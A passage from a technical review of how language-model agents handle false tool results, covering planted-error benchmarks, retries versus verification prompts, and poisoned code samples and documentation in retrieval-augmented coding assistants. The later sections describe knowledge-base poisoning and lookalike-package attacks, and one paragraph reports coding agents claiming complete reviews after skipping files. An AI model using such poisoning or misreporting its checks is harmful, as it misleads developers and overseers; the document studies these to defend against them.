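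The assumption that a run's tool results are either all true or all misleading matters a lot. A real tool may fail on one call and work on the next, and Qwen's score of 39.1 shows that such a run can still go well. But if one wrong result ruined a run, the tool would need to be much more reliable on each call. If each call is right 95% of the time, a run of five calls is free of errors only 77% of the time, just short of GPT-4o's threshold. The formula also treats a wrong answer as no worse than a missing one. If a false answer does more damage than "I don't know", the threshold should be higher.

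A better fallback raises the threshold only if the agent doesn't also get better at rejecting false results. An agent that recognised and ignored every false result would have $W = F$, and the threshold would be zero. The 2024 calculator study by Sun and colleagues is an early example, although its prompts with and without the calculator weren't matched.

| Model | Correct calculator | No calculator | Broken calculator | Break-even reliability |
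|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98.7% | 85.3% | 22.7% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 | 97.7% | 89.7% | 76.0% | 0.63 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 98.3% | 90.3% | 83.7% | 0.45 |

The last column is again a new calculation. Gemini-1.5 had the best fallback of the three but the lowest threshold, because it lost little when the calculator was wrong. GPT-3.5's drop of 62.6 points is larger than the 47% maximum given in the paper's text.

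### Two kinds of fallback

A model may answer differently just because a tool is present, so asking it the same questions without any tools may not accurately measure its fallback. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 simple questions that needed no tool. The models answered 98.2% correctly without tools, but only 63.5% when a related, unnecessary tool was available.

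Most of the loss occurred in four of the six models, while Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B were almost unaffected. Unnecessary calls explain only part of the loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in just 7.8% of cases. It could identify an anemometer without tools, but with a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the instructions recovered most of the lost answers.

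A fallback measured without tools may therefore overstate what an agent can do after it has rejected a tool result. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by keeping the agent in the same loop and withholding only the evidence. In their data, Qwen2.5-7B answered 73 of 300 questions correctly when asked directly and 60 in the loop without evidence. A developer deciding whether to connect a tool at all should compare it with the model's direct score, but the in-loop score is the relevant fallback for an agent that already has a doubtful result.

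### Do stronger models judge tools better?

Stronger models' higher fallback would be less of a concern if they were much better at spotting false results, but the evidence for that is mixed. In tests by Yang and colleagues, larger models generally adopted fewer false results, though not with every tool, and four leading models still adopted about half of the false search results. When Iannillo and colleagues injected MCP faults, the larger model had no detectable advantage.

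*When the Tool Decides* reports a case where larger models deferred more to their tool. Agents sorted scientific papers into 40 subject classes with the help of a graph neural network, a program trained to predict a paper's class from its content and its citation links to other papers. Among Qwen2.5 models, the agent's answer matched the tool's prediction 60% of the time with 1.5 billion parameters, 97% with 3 billion and 98% with 7 billion. An even smaller model could hardly use the tool. The agents could also request a score that indicates when the network is likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases the 7-billion-parameter model made a single call and accepted the predicted class.

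The researchers also tested the agent with a different tool, which looked up the known classes of linked papers, and with no tool. The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model, depending on how many of the linked papers belong to the same class as the paper being classified.

| Neighbours in the same class | Agent with neural network | Neural network alone | Agent with neighbour lookup | Agent without tools |
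|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29% | 30% | 13% | 16% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 40% | 20% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 81% | 42% |

Deferring to the network was better than using no tool in all three groups. The agent still lost something by deferring, because the lookup tool was better for papers whose neighbours mostly shared their class. The researchers put the loss at 12 to 22 percentage points, but they measured it against a selector that no real agent could match, since it picks the best method for each paper after the fact.

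Agents that deferred less to the network didn't show better judgement either. Those built on Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B agreed with it in only 53% and 60% of cases. They got 32% and 36% of the papers right, while the network alone got 49%, so they would have done better by copying it. The study shows that a more capable model can defer to a tool more, but deference rose among very small models of one family and had almost stopped rising by 3 billion parameters.

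*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) used 542 factual questions to test whether models reject false tool results and accept true ones. It first asked each model for its best answer without a tool, then gave it a true or false tool result. When their own answer was correct and the tool result was false, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept their answer in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. When their own answer was wrong and the tool was right, they followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly better on both measures, at 21% and 96%, but it still gave up its correct answer about four times out of five when the tool was wrong. The larger model was also newer and ran in a compressed form, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

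Models may keep their own judgement more often when they can look at the evidence themselves. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested agents that answer questions about images with tools for reading text, detecting objects and similar tasks. They had an agent built on Qwen3-VL-30B give an answer just before and just after each of 15,782 tool calls. The tool's output turned a wrong answer into a right one in 11.8% of calls and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.9%.

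The researchers then used another model to check a sample of tool outputs against the images. In 309 cases, the agent had judged the image correctly before receiving a wrong output. The wrong output led the agent to abandon that judgement in 43 of these cases, or 13.9%. This estimate is rough because two rounds of checking disagreed on 35% of the sampled outputs. Still, the agent apparently kept its correct answer in most cases, perhaps because it could still see the image or because many of the errors had little to do with the question.

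Tool reports that directly contradicted the image had a much stronger effect. Liu and colleagues showed the model photographs containing a certain object and told it that a detector had or hadn't found the object. The model's average probability that the object was visible was 99.3% after the true message and 14.2% after the false one. Independent evidence evidently isn't enough to protect an agent from a wrong tool report if the agent gives the report more weight.

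### Warnings and repeated queries

Liu and colleagues told the model to distrust tool outputs that contradicted the image. In this test, the warning raised the probability of the correct answer after a false output from 14.2% to 46.1%, and barely changed it after a true one. Even with the warning, the wrong answer was still more likely after a false output.

Zhang and colleagues found smaller benefits from warning agents that a tool might be unreliable. They corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of the evidence, and the warning raised HotpotQA scores by 2.9 to 5.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 1.4 to 4.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen agents that expressed more doubt in their first step were more likely to fail, so sounding uncertain didn't mean they used the evidence more carefully.

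Warnings can also make a model worse at using correct tool results and responding to explicit errors. When Varlamov and colleagues warned Llama-3.1-8B that a result might be unreliable, the model kept its correct answers 13 percentage points more often. But it followed correct results 7 points less often, and it declined to answer after explicit tool errors 61 points less often. When they instead allowed the model to withhold an answer and report the conflict, it followed correct results in only 24% of cases, down from 88%.

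Training had similar side effects in some models. After fine-tuning, Mistral-7B kept 53% of its correct answers, up from about 11%, but it followed correct tools much less often. Gemma-2-9B improved on both measures. This suggests that models can be trained to rely on tools selectively, though the same method can make another model rely less on tools even when they are correct.

Repeating a query is a more direct check. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the program around the agent drew two results for each query and compared their wording. If the wording overlapped enough, the agent received a result; otherwise, it received a message that there were no results. This check never let a corrupted result through, yet it raised Qwen's score by only 0.5 to 5.9 points and lowered Llama's by 1.7 to 4.8.

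The check rejected a lot of good evidence. With 30% corruption, it accepted 527 of 1,043 results, although about 70% of the individual results were true. This is probably because both draws had to be true to match, which happens about 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The check also can't catch an error that repeats in every draw, like the faulty calculator's in the same paper.

### Why rejection depends on the fallback

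When a filter rejects misleading evidence, the agent's expected score rises from $W$ to $F$. When it rejects true evidence by mistake, the score falls from $C$ to $F$. Under the same assumption about whole runs as before, let $a$ be the share of misleading runs in which the filter rejects the evidence and $b$ the share of true runs in which it does so by mistake. The change in the average score is then:

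$$\Delta = (1-q)\,a\,(F-W) - q\,b\,(C-F)$$

If half of the HotpotQA runs were misleading, a perfect filter would add about 25 points to GPT-4o's average but only 1.4 to Llama-3.1-8B's, because Llama would still have to answer from its own poor knowledge. If the filter also rejected 8% of the true runs, Llama's gain would disappear. GPT-4o would score higher than it would without the filter even if the filter rejected every true run, which amounts to switching the tool off. These figures are also new calculations, but they fit the measured harm to Llama from repeated queries.

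Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within a single model. They divided the 300 questions by whether Qwen2.5-7B could answer them when asked directly. At 70% corruption, the repeated-query check raised the success rate by 27.4 percentage points on the 73 questions the model could answer and lowered it by 1.3 points on the other 227. When they instead divided the questions by whether the agent had succeeded in the loop without evidence, the check raised the success rate by 50.0 points on the questions where it had succeeded and lowered it by 5.4 points on the rest. This larger contrast partly follows from how the questions were divided, because an agent whose results are nearly all rejected is almost repeating its run without evidence.

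The benefit on questions the model knows is well supported when corruption is high. The evidence for harm on other questions is weak, because most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance and the results didn't consistently meet the threshold the researchers set in advance. A cautious reading is that rejecting bad evidence helps when the model has its own answer and does little otherwise.

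For questions the model can't answer, a better fallback would be another source or saying "I don't know". HotpotQA scores give no credit for admitting ignorance, so they can't measure its value. Remedies may even make models less likely to admit ignorance. In tests by Varlamov and colleagues, 19 of 20 combinations of method and model reduced how often the model declined to answer after a tool error or when a question had no answer.

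### Calling tools selectively

An agent could also avoid some false results by not calling a tool it doesn't need. Models are not very good at this decision. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a tool as necessary if the model failed a question at least once in ten tries without it. Across four small models, the decision whether to call a tool didn't match this need on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions.

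Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to call it when needed on 39.0%. The criterion for needing the tool is strict, since a model that is right nine times out of ten may reasonably answer without it. Simple classifiers could often tell from a model's internal activations whether it needed the tool, and most of the mismatches arose because the model's action didn't follow that signal. The main problem therefore doesn't seem to be that models lack information about their limits.

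Training may be partly responsible for unnecessary tool calls. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), rewarding a model only for correct final answers encourages them because the reward ignores the number of calls. A more balanced reward cut unnecessary calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy. Training models on the limits of their own knowledge cut tool use by 82.8% and improved accuracy.

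Liu and colleagues left the agent unchanged and added a small classifier, called a gate, between it and its image tools. Before each call, the gate reads the conversation so far and the proposed call, then runs the call or skips it. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-30B, with the gate trained either on a separate set of image questions or on the agent's runs on the test benchmarks. Those runs covered nearly all the questions in four of the five benchmarks, so the second result probably overstates how well the gate works.

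| Method | Accuracy | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 70.8% | 2.73 |
| Instruction to use tools sparingly | 69.8% | 2.40 |
| Agent judges whether each call is worthwhile | 60.0% | 5.88 |
| Gate trained on separate questions | 71.2% | 1.00 |
| Gate trained on the test benchmarks | 72.5% | 1.02 |

The gate removed almost two thirds of the calls without reducing accuracy, so it is mainly a way to save money. It learns which calls tend to help but cannot check whether a particular result will be false. A simpler gate, also trained on the test benchmarks, considered only the type of tool and reached 72.1%, so most of the gain there came from learning which tools were rarely worth calling. A developer could learn much of this by measuring each tool's effect separately.

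Skipping tool calls can also lower accuracy. For the larger Qwen3-VL-235B, a gate trained on separate questions left accuracy at about 75%, but one trained on the test benchmarks lowered it from 75.2% to 73.9%, probably because it skipped some of the few calls that the stronger model needed. In *When the Tool Decides*, a rule that chose between the neural network and the neighbour lookup raised accuracy from 71% to 83% on papers with similar neighbours, but lowered it from 29% to 18% on papers with mostly dissimilar neighbours, for no overall gain. The researchers estimated that even the best rule based on the available signals, such as the network's confidence, would achieve at most about a third of a perfect selector's gain.

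## A data agent given the right number with the wrong label

When a tool returns a false summary of a table, a data agent can usually check the table itself, which is a better fallback than its own memory. Tao and Yin (2026) tested whether agents do this. In their example, a tool correctly reports that the highest revenue of any store is $450,000 but attributes it to Store A, although the source table lists it under Store B.

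The rows below are invented to fit the example.

| Store | Period | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A | January to June | $180,000 |
| A | July to December | $200,000 |
| B | January to June | $210,000 |
| B | July to December | $240,000 |

A cautious agent might ask whether $450,000 is a reasonable amount for one store, or whether it is less than the revenue of both stores together. It passes both tests because the number is true. The agent could even recalculate the highest total and still miss the error:

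```python
totals = sales.groupby("store")["revenue"].sum()
totals.max()      # 450000
totals.idxmax()   # "B"
```

The second line returns the amount the tool reported, which might make the agent more confident in Store A. Only the third line exposes the mistake, because it uses the rows to look up which store the amount belongs to.

Ordinary software can make this kind of mistake too. Stokes (2022), in *Bug #106856 Wrong result from MySQL Shell for VS Code*, reported that a query for cities and their countries returned country names in both columns, so the first row read "Aruba, Aruba". Both columns were headed "Name", which may have been the cause. A person would probably notice that error quickly, but two swapped store names would look normal.

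Agents in *RITE*'s shopping tasks noticed 34% of the shifted numbers but only 10% to 12% of the wrong product or interest categories. A category such as "blockchain" is valid in itself, so it looks wrong to an agent only if the agent remembers that the user mostly watches local football.

### Paired runs over unchanged data

Tao and Yin ran each task in two versions, with the same model, tools, limits and source tables. In the clean version, the agent received the tool results unchanged. In the other, a program between the agent and its tools ran each call normally, then altered the part of a result that mattered for the answer. In most tests, it altered only one result per run.

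The main set has 118 tasks. In 58 of them the planted error is numerical, such as a total multiplied by some factor or two items swapped in a ranking. The other 60 have labelling or evidence errors, such as swapped names, swapped treatment and control groups, or an outdated description of the data. A further 13 tasks require the agent to combine two tables.

The researchers recorded what each agent did after it received a false result as well as whether its answer was right. Let $E$ be the runs in which the agent received the false result. Within $E$, let $A$ be the runs whose final answer contains the falsehood and $R$ those with the right answer. Let $D$ be the runs in which the agent pointed out a specific problem, and $V$ those in which it carried out a new check, such as adding up the rows again. The three main measures are:

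$$\text{adoption without checking} = \frac{|A \setminus (D \cup V)|}{|E|}$$

$$\text{adoption after checking} = \frac{|A \cap V|}{|E|}$$

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{|R \cap (D \cup V)|}{|E|}$$

A remark that the result "may need verification" counts as neither $D$ nor $V$, because it produces no new evidence. A new calculation counts as a check even if its result is false, so an agent that adopts a falsehood after checking may never have seen the truth.

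### Effects by model and type of error

With GPT-5.4-mini, the false results lowered task success by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the agent framework (LangGraph, smolagents or AutoGen). Tao and Yin also compared three models on a subset of 58 tasks. The table gives average success across the frameworks.

| Model | Numerical, clean | Numerical, altered | Labelling, clean | Labelling, altered |
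|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99% | 49% | 100% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 78% | 94% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 86% | 53% | 100% | 67% |

The averages hide large differences between frameworks. Qwen completed 38% of the altered numerical tasks in LangGraph and 68% in AutoGen.

The next table averages over all nine combinations of model and framework. The last two columns cover only runs in which the agent received the false result.

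| Planted error | Task success | Agent checked | Adopted without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled total | 50% | 21% | 62% |
| Swapped ranking | 58% | 17% | 37% |
| Swapped labels | 59% | 21% | 55% |
| Swapped treatment and control | 59% | 18% | 50% |
| Outdated description of the data | 65% | 67% | 33% |
| One-sided search results | 69% | 44% | 22% |
| Swapped columns | 96% | 46% | 0% |

Scaled totals did slightly more harm than wrong labels, although recalculating the totals from the rows would have exposed them. Agents rarely checked for either error. In one labelling task, the tool returned "Control" with the value 0.145, which belonged to the treatment group. An agent without extra instructions repeated the mistake, while one with a checklist looked at the rows again and answered "Treatment".

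### A second attempt or an instruction to verify

Tao and Yin then compared four ways of running Claude Haiku 4.5 in LangGraph on the 118 tasks. The first was a single run. The second was a plain retry, in which the agent started the question over without its first answer, and the second answer counted. The third added an instruction to verify, so the second run received the first answer as an untrusted claim and had to recalculate it. The fourth also gave the agent a checklist in both runs, reminding it to consider a value's expected range, its label and the evidence behind it.

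| Method | Success, clean | Success, one altered result | Seconds per altered run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0.99 | 0.89 | 17 |
| Plain retry | 0.99 | 1.00 | 36 |
| Instruction to verify | 0.92 | 0.90 | 34 |
| Checklist | 0.98 | 0.97 | 40 |

The plain retry beat the single run by 11 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 17. The instruction to verify seems to have achieved almost nothing, and it doubled the time taken. Runs with that instruction also scored worse than the single run when every tool result was true, so false results can't explain all of their errors.

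The scoring probably explains part of this. A program graded these answers, and two people separately graded a sample that included 20 tasks under all four methods. On those tasks with altered results, the program scored the instruction to verify at 80%, but the human graders scored it at 100%, the same as the plain retry. They scored the checklist at 95% and the single run at 80%. In an earlier human review of 20 other tasks, all four methods scored 85%.

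Asking an agent to verify its answer therefore has no demonstrated advantage over asking the question twice, though the evidence does not show that it is worse. This matters because a developer who compared the checklist only with a single run would see a gain of eight points and credit the checklist.

Yang and colleagues also found that prompts to verify had modest effects when search, sub-agents or code execution returned false results. They did not test a plain retry for comparison.

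Experiments on coding and mathematics problems support using this comparison. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, three times each. Given a description of the dataset and one attempt, it got 46 of 90 answers exactly right. When it could retry failed programs up to twice, it got 69 exactly right, whether it saw the error message or only received the original request again.

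These retries began only when a program failed to run or produced badly formed output. A program that ran normally but selected the wrong series was not retried, and about a fifth of the programs that ran still gave a wrong answer. The dataset description, which explained the codes for each category and unit, helped more with errors of meaning. It reduced the number of answers with the wrong filters from 39 to 4.

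Showing a model its earlier attempt can even hurt its performance. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested small coding models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When the models were shown their failed program, 33% to 68% of their next attempts were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. The smallest model eventually solved 74.9% of the tasks with fresh attempts and 68.8% when shown its failures, but the difference almost disappeared at 7 billion parameters. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. None of the seven methods tested, including self-criticism and debate, reliably beat taking the most common answer from repeated attempts with the same amount of compute.

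This attachment to a first answer, known as anchoring, could have held back Tao and Yin's verifying agents, because they also saw an earlier answer. Tao and Yin's next experiment suggests that anchoring mattered much less than the data the agents received the second time.

### What the second attempt could see

In the comparison of the four methods, the program altered one result and left all later ones alone, including any in the second run. The alteration usually happened in the first attempt, so the plain retry started over with true data, and an agent could succeed without suspecting anything. Zhang and colleagues' search agent likewise recovered most of its score when only the first result was wrong.

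Tao and Yin tried to test this explanation by allowing a new alteration in the second run. In a set of 16 tasks, false results reached the second run of the plain retry 12 times instead of once, but the number of tasks solved fell only from 16 to 15. With the checklist, it fell from 16 to 13. These differences are too small to confirm or rule out the explanation, and the tasks were easy enough that a single run solved all 16 despite the false results.

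A more tightly controlled experiment used 24 questions about three public tables of data on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. Every run began with the same request for a figure, such as a mean or a count. The tool returned the figure three times in one result, once as a number and twice as text. With the true result, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 24 questions correctly. It still got 20 right when the researchers altered only the number, but none when they altered both text versions as well.

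The 20 correct answers show that, in tests of this kind, an agent may seem to resist a false result when it has only read a correct copy of the value elsewhere in the same message.

The researchers then took the 24 runs that had ended with a false answer and continued each in two ways. The agent received either the whole earlier conversation with a request to check it (a review) or only the original question (a retry). In both cases it got a new result for the same figure, either true or false in all three places. With two repetitions per question, there were 48 runs in each group.

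| Second stage | New evidence true | New evidence false |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | 48 of 48 correct | 0 of 48 correct |
| Review | 47 of 48 correct | 0 of 48 correct |

The one review that failed with true evidence kept requesting pages of raw values until it reached its limit. The other reviewers corrected the false answer even though they could see it. When the new evidence was false, all 48 retries and 46 of the 48 reviews gave the planted number, and the other two reviews applied a unit conversion to it twice.

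In the runs with false evidence, the agent could still have found the right answer because the raw rows were unaltered. It could have checked a false mean by requesting the sum and the count, then dividing the sum by the count. The instructions warned that tool outputs might be inaccurate, but no agent in those 96 runs successfully made such a query. The experiment supplied the new result automatically, so it can't show how often agents would decide to check on their own. It does show that looking again at the same faulty output helps very little, whichever instruction prompts it.

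### Checking without recovering

Tao and Yin also let the program alter results repeatedly, with a 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of altering each result it could target. They ran the three two-run methods on 131 tasks at each probability, for a total of 1,572 runs. The agent received a false result in 1,054 of these runs. In 101 runs, it checked and still gave the false answer, which is 6% of all runs and about 10% of those with a false result.

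In 78 of the 101 runs, the agents checked as a careful user would ask, but every relevant check also returned altered data. The other 23 runs included at least one unaltered check, though unaltered data is not always enough to answer the question. The researchers' program could match the data to the correct answer in only one of these 23 runs, and nobody had confirmed that case by hand. The runs therefore provide little evidence that agents saw the right answer and rejected it.

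When the program altered every result it could, no agent adopted a falsehood without checking. But among the runs that contained a falsehood, agents adopted it after checking in 11% to 27% of the numerical runs and 3% to 12% of the labelling runs, depending on the method.

A better check was possible in most cases. The researchers wrote a fixed script that read the raw data, and they tested it on the tasks whose planted error was clear enough to count. The script got the right answer in all 108 single-table tasks, even with repeated alterations. It got the right answer in only 2 of the 11 tasks that combined tables, because in those tasks the program also altered the raw data before it reached the script.

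Agents can also go wrong after a useful check. In *RITE*, agents called the tool behind a false value again in 147 runs. They got the correct value in 87 of these runs, and in the other 60 they got neither the correct value nor the original false one. In 58% of all the runs in which an agent noticed a problem, the false value was still the latest output it had from that tool. Counting how often agents express doubt, or even check, would therefore overstate how often they recover.

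*DRNOISE* (2026) separates finding evidence from using it. Its research agents had to piece together an answer from scattered records while a false report directly stated a different one. GPT-5.4 answered 12 of 100 questions correctly. It answered 63 correctly when a report that directly stated the true answer replaced one of the indirect sources. When the researchers gave the model all the original records at once, it answered 91 correctly despite a false summary. Most of the difficulty was in obtaining the records, though some agents kept the false answer even after finding decisive evidence against it.

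### How independent a check needs to be

Tao and Yin distinguish three ways a check can be independent: it can avoid copying the doubtful result, obtain evidence by a new action, or use a different source. Adding up the rows by store does the first two, which is enough when a faulty summary tool has swapped the labels. But if somebody had typed the wrong store name into the table, the agent would need a source outside the table, such as the stores' own receipts, to find the error.

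The benchmark's original tasks offered no different source, so every check used the same tables, often through the same software. Even a perfect score would therefore have shown only that an agent could catch errors made after the data left the table.

A second model is not automatically an independent check either, because it may read the same false result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that verifiers often have the same information as the agent they are checking. It cites a study in which, in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped some of the files they had to review. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The paper recommends that an agent state what it checked and where. In the store example, the agent could write "I added up the revenue rows for each store in the sales table" instead of "verified", so that the user knows which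 errors the check could have caught.

### Errors that nobody planted

The benchmark's tables are small and synthetic, and the researchers chose each error because it would change the answer, so the results show how agents respond to such errors but not how often real tools make them. Of 3,319 recorded alterations, 204 had a known flaw, usually because the program that planted the errors changed the first number in the result instead of the one that mattered. Leaving out the affected type of task did not change the main comparison, and the plain retry still beat the single run by 12 points.

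*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines naturally occurring errors in DS-STAR, a data agent with a built-in verification step, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. In 405 of the 580 runs that scored zero, the agent delivered a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a problem. These were mostly errors in the agent's own analysis, and the tools had correctly run the wrong code. But the result can look very much like a tool's labelling error. In one task, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without matching the ranks, which produced a tidy table of 25 rows with most entries next to the wrong partner.

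Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR that compares each step of an analysis with what the agent has already seen of the data. It rejects the merge because it has recorded that both inputs have several rows and the agent has given no rule for pairing the rows. It would also reject a filter for "United States" if a complete list of the column's values contained only "USA" and "Canada". If the agent had seen only part of the column, RADAR would allow the filter, since "United States" might appear in the rest. The agent receives the reason for each rejection and decides how to revise its analysis.

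With the same underlying model, RADAR produced 289 silent errors on the 1,054 tasks, compared with 405 for DS-STAR, and failed to deliver a result on 24 tasks, compared with 84. Mistakes in transforming data, such as the bad merge, fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered results, but mistakes in choosing the data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. An agent can pick the wrong table or time period and still analyse it consistently, so checking the result against that data doesn't reveal the mistake.

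## Wrong documentation and code examples in coding assistants

A data agent that doubts a summary can go back to the table. Similarly, a coding assistant can run a function from the library installed on the developer's machine to see how it behaves. But assistants often write code from a documentation page or a sample program, and an error in either can end up in the finished program.

### How an error gets from a page into a program

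Assistants look up documentation because their own knowledge of libraries goes out of date. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) gave models no documentation and had them write 100 Python programs for fast-changing frameworks such as LangChain. Of these programs, 84 had at least one library-related error. The most common error was importing a component from the wrong place, which can happen when developers reorganise a library after the model's training.

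Upstash's Context7 server supplies current documentation through two MCP tools, one that finds the library and one that queries its documentation, according to MCPProxy's *ContextCrush, DockerDash, and the Death of Trusted MCP Servers* (2026). Finding the right library can be difficult. A query about the web framework Next.js returns dozens of related sources, according to Upstash's *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025), and the model has to choose among them.

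Other assistants use a search program, called a retriever, to find relevant samples in a collection of code. The retriever scores each sample by how well it matches the request. It may count shared words or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A second program may then reorder the best matches. The top few samples are added to the prompt with the request, and the model uses both to write its code. Both programs rank samples by relevance, not by correctness or security, so when a user requests a function for downloading files, an insecure sample can rank as high as a secure one.

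In an invented example, a developer wants a function that creates password-reset links. Each link needs a random token that nobody can guess. The library's `random_token` function measures `size` in bits, but the documentation server has a faulty entry:

```text
random_token(size)
    Return a random token in hexadecimal.
    size: length of the token in bytes
```

Sixteen bytes is a common length for such a token, so the assistant writes:

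```python
def reset_link():
    return "/reset?token=" + random_token(size=16)
```

The function runs and the link works, but the token has 16 bits instead of 128. An attacker could try all 65,536 possible tokens if the website doesn't limit attempts.

If the entry had instead given the parameter the wrong name, such as `length`, the mistake would have been easier to catch because Python would have raised an error on the first call. Calling a function that the library no longer contains also raises an error, but a wrong unit or a missing security check often doesn't.

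### Insecure samples in a code collection

In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models reproduce a vulnerability from sample code. They used 12,053 functions from real projects in C, C++, Java and Python, each with a secure and a vulnerable version. The sample collection initially contained only the secure versions. For each request, the researchers added one or more vulnerable functions that resembled the request, then asked a model to write the requested function with one retrieved sample in the prompt. Another model judged whether the new code was vulnerable.

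The table shows the share of vulnerable programs when the retriever compared embeddings.

| Model | Clean collection | One vulnerable sample added | Nine added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 34% | 37% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 29% | 48% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 25% | 44% | 50% |

One sample is about 0.008% of the collection. According to the paper's abstract, a single sample can make up to 48% of the generated code vulnerable, but 29% of CodeLlama's code was already vulnerable with the clean collection, so the sample added 19 percentage points.

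The effect depends heavily on whether the retriever selects the bad sample. After the researchers added one, the retriever in the table selected a vulnerable sample for 38% of requests. If the whole increase in vulnerable programs came from those requests, the sample made an otherwise secure program vulnerable in about 40% to 50% of them. A retriever that matches words selected a vulnerable sample for only 5% of requests, and the share of vulnerable programs rose by three to six points. Part of that smaller increase is probably noise, since a sample can't influence a program if the model never sees it.

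The judge is one likely source of noise, since it was right in only 77% to 81% of the cases the researchers checked by hand. False alarms could account for much of the 18% to 29% in the clean runs, so the increases are more reliable than the absolute levels.

An attacker who doesn't know what developers will ask for needs many more samples to poison a collection. Lin and colleagues chose vulnerable samples to cover common tasks and added enough of them to equal 20% of the collection's original size, but this raised the share of CodeLlama's code that was vulnerable only from 29% to 36%.

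In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) added 85 altered functions to the same 12,053 secure ones, making up 0.7% of the enlarged collection. Each altered function matched one test request and contained a particular weakness. In one case, a function for downloading log files no longer checked that the requested file was in the log folder. For all 85 requests, the matching function was among the three samples that reached the model.

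The weakness then appeared in 68 of 85 programs by Qwen 3.5 9B, 79 by Code Llama 13B and 68 by DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B. Code Llama still produced the weakness in 25 programs when given secure functions instead of the altered ones, so the altered functions raised the share of its programs with the weakness from 29% to 93%. The paper gives no such baseline for the other two models. The counts also depend on which model judges the programs, since a second judge found the weakness in all 85 of Qwen's.

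The increase for Code Llama is much larger than in the 2025 study, probably in large part because every request retrieved its altered function. The 0.7% figure also doesn't mean that any small amount of bad code would have this effect. Each altered function was designed for one request, so only about one function in 12,000 was designed for any given request. Gadey and colleagues also tried 50 tasks that involved the same kinds of weakness but for which they had prepared no function. The model received an altered function in eight of these tasks, and six of the eight programs had the weakness. Without a clean run of the same tasks, it is unclear how many of the six would have been vulnerable anyway.

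The altered functions also had comments that falsely described the code as safe, but these made little difference. Without them, Code Llama still reproduced the weakness in 77 programs. It seems to have copied the pattern in the code regardless of the comments.

### Do code-quality tools notice?

*ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) tested whether the automatic checks many developers run on new code flag poisoned documentation. The poisoned documentation recommends a lookalike package, such as `matplotlib_safe` instead of the plotting library `matplotlib`. If an attacker has published a package under that name, a developer who installs and uses it may run the attacker's code.

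The researchers had DeepSeek-v3 write programs for three libraries from clean and poisoned documentation. They then checked the programs with Bandit, which searches Python code for known security problems, Pylint, which gives a quality score out of 10, and Flake8, which counts syntax and style errors. The table shows how the averages changed with poisoned documentation. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least that large if poisoning had no effect.

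| Library | Security issues | Serious security issues | Pylint score | Flake8 errors | Programs importing the planted package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib | −0.03 (0.346) | −0.03 (0.346) | −0.14 (0.797) | +1.50 (0.021) | 27.4% |
| numpy | −0.01 (1.000) | −0.01 (1.000) | −0.63 (0.033) | +0.23 (0.401) | 1.5% |
| pandas | +0.01 (0.824) | +0.02 (0.572) | −0.07 (0.780) | +0.61 (0.433) | 16.3% |

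Ye and colleagues conclude that there is no significant difference. Two of the 12 p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, and both point to lower quality. However, running many tests makes a chance result more likely, so the researchers divided the threshold by four, the number of measures for each library. Neither p-value meets the corrected threshold of 0.0125, and correcting for all 12 tests would lower it to about 0.004. The conclusion is therefore correct, but it doesn't establish that quality stayed the same, because a test of this size could easily have missed a small decline.

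The bigger problem is that most of the programs in the comparison never imported the planted package, as shown in the last column, which comes from a different part of the paper. For numpy, only about one in 67 did, so even if Bandit had flagged every planted import, the average would have risen by just 0.015 issues per program. GPT-4o mini would have been a better choice for this test, since it imported the planted matplotlib package in 67.7% of cases. It would be better still to compare only the programs that contain a planted import with the same programs using the real library.

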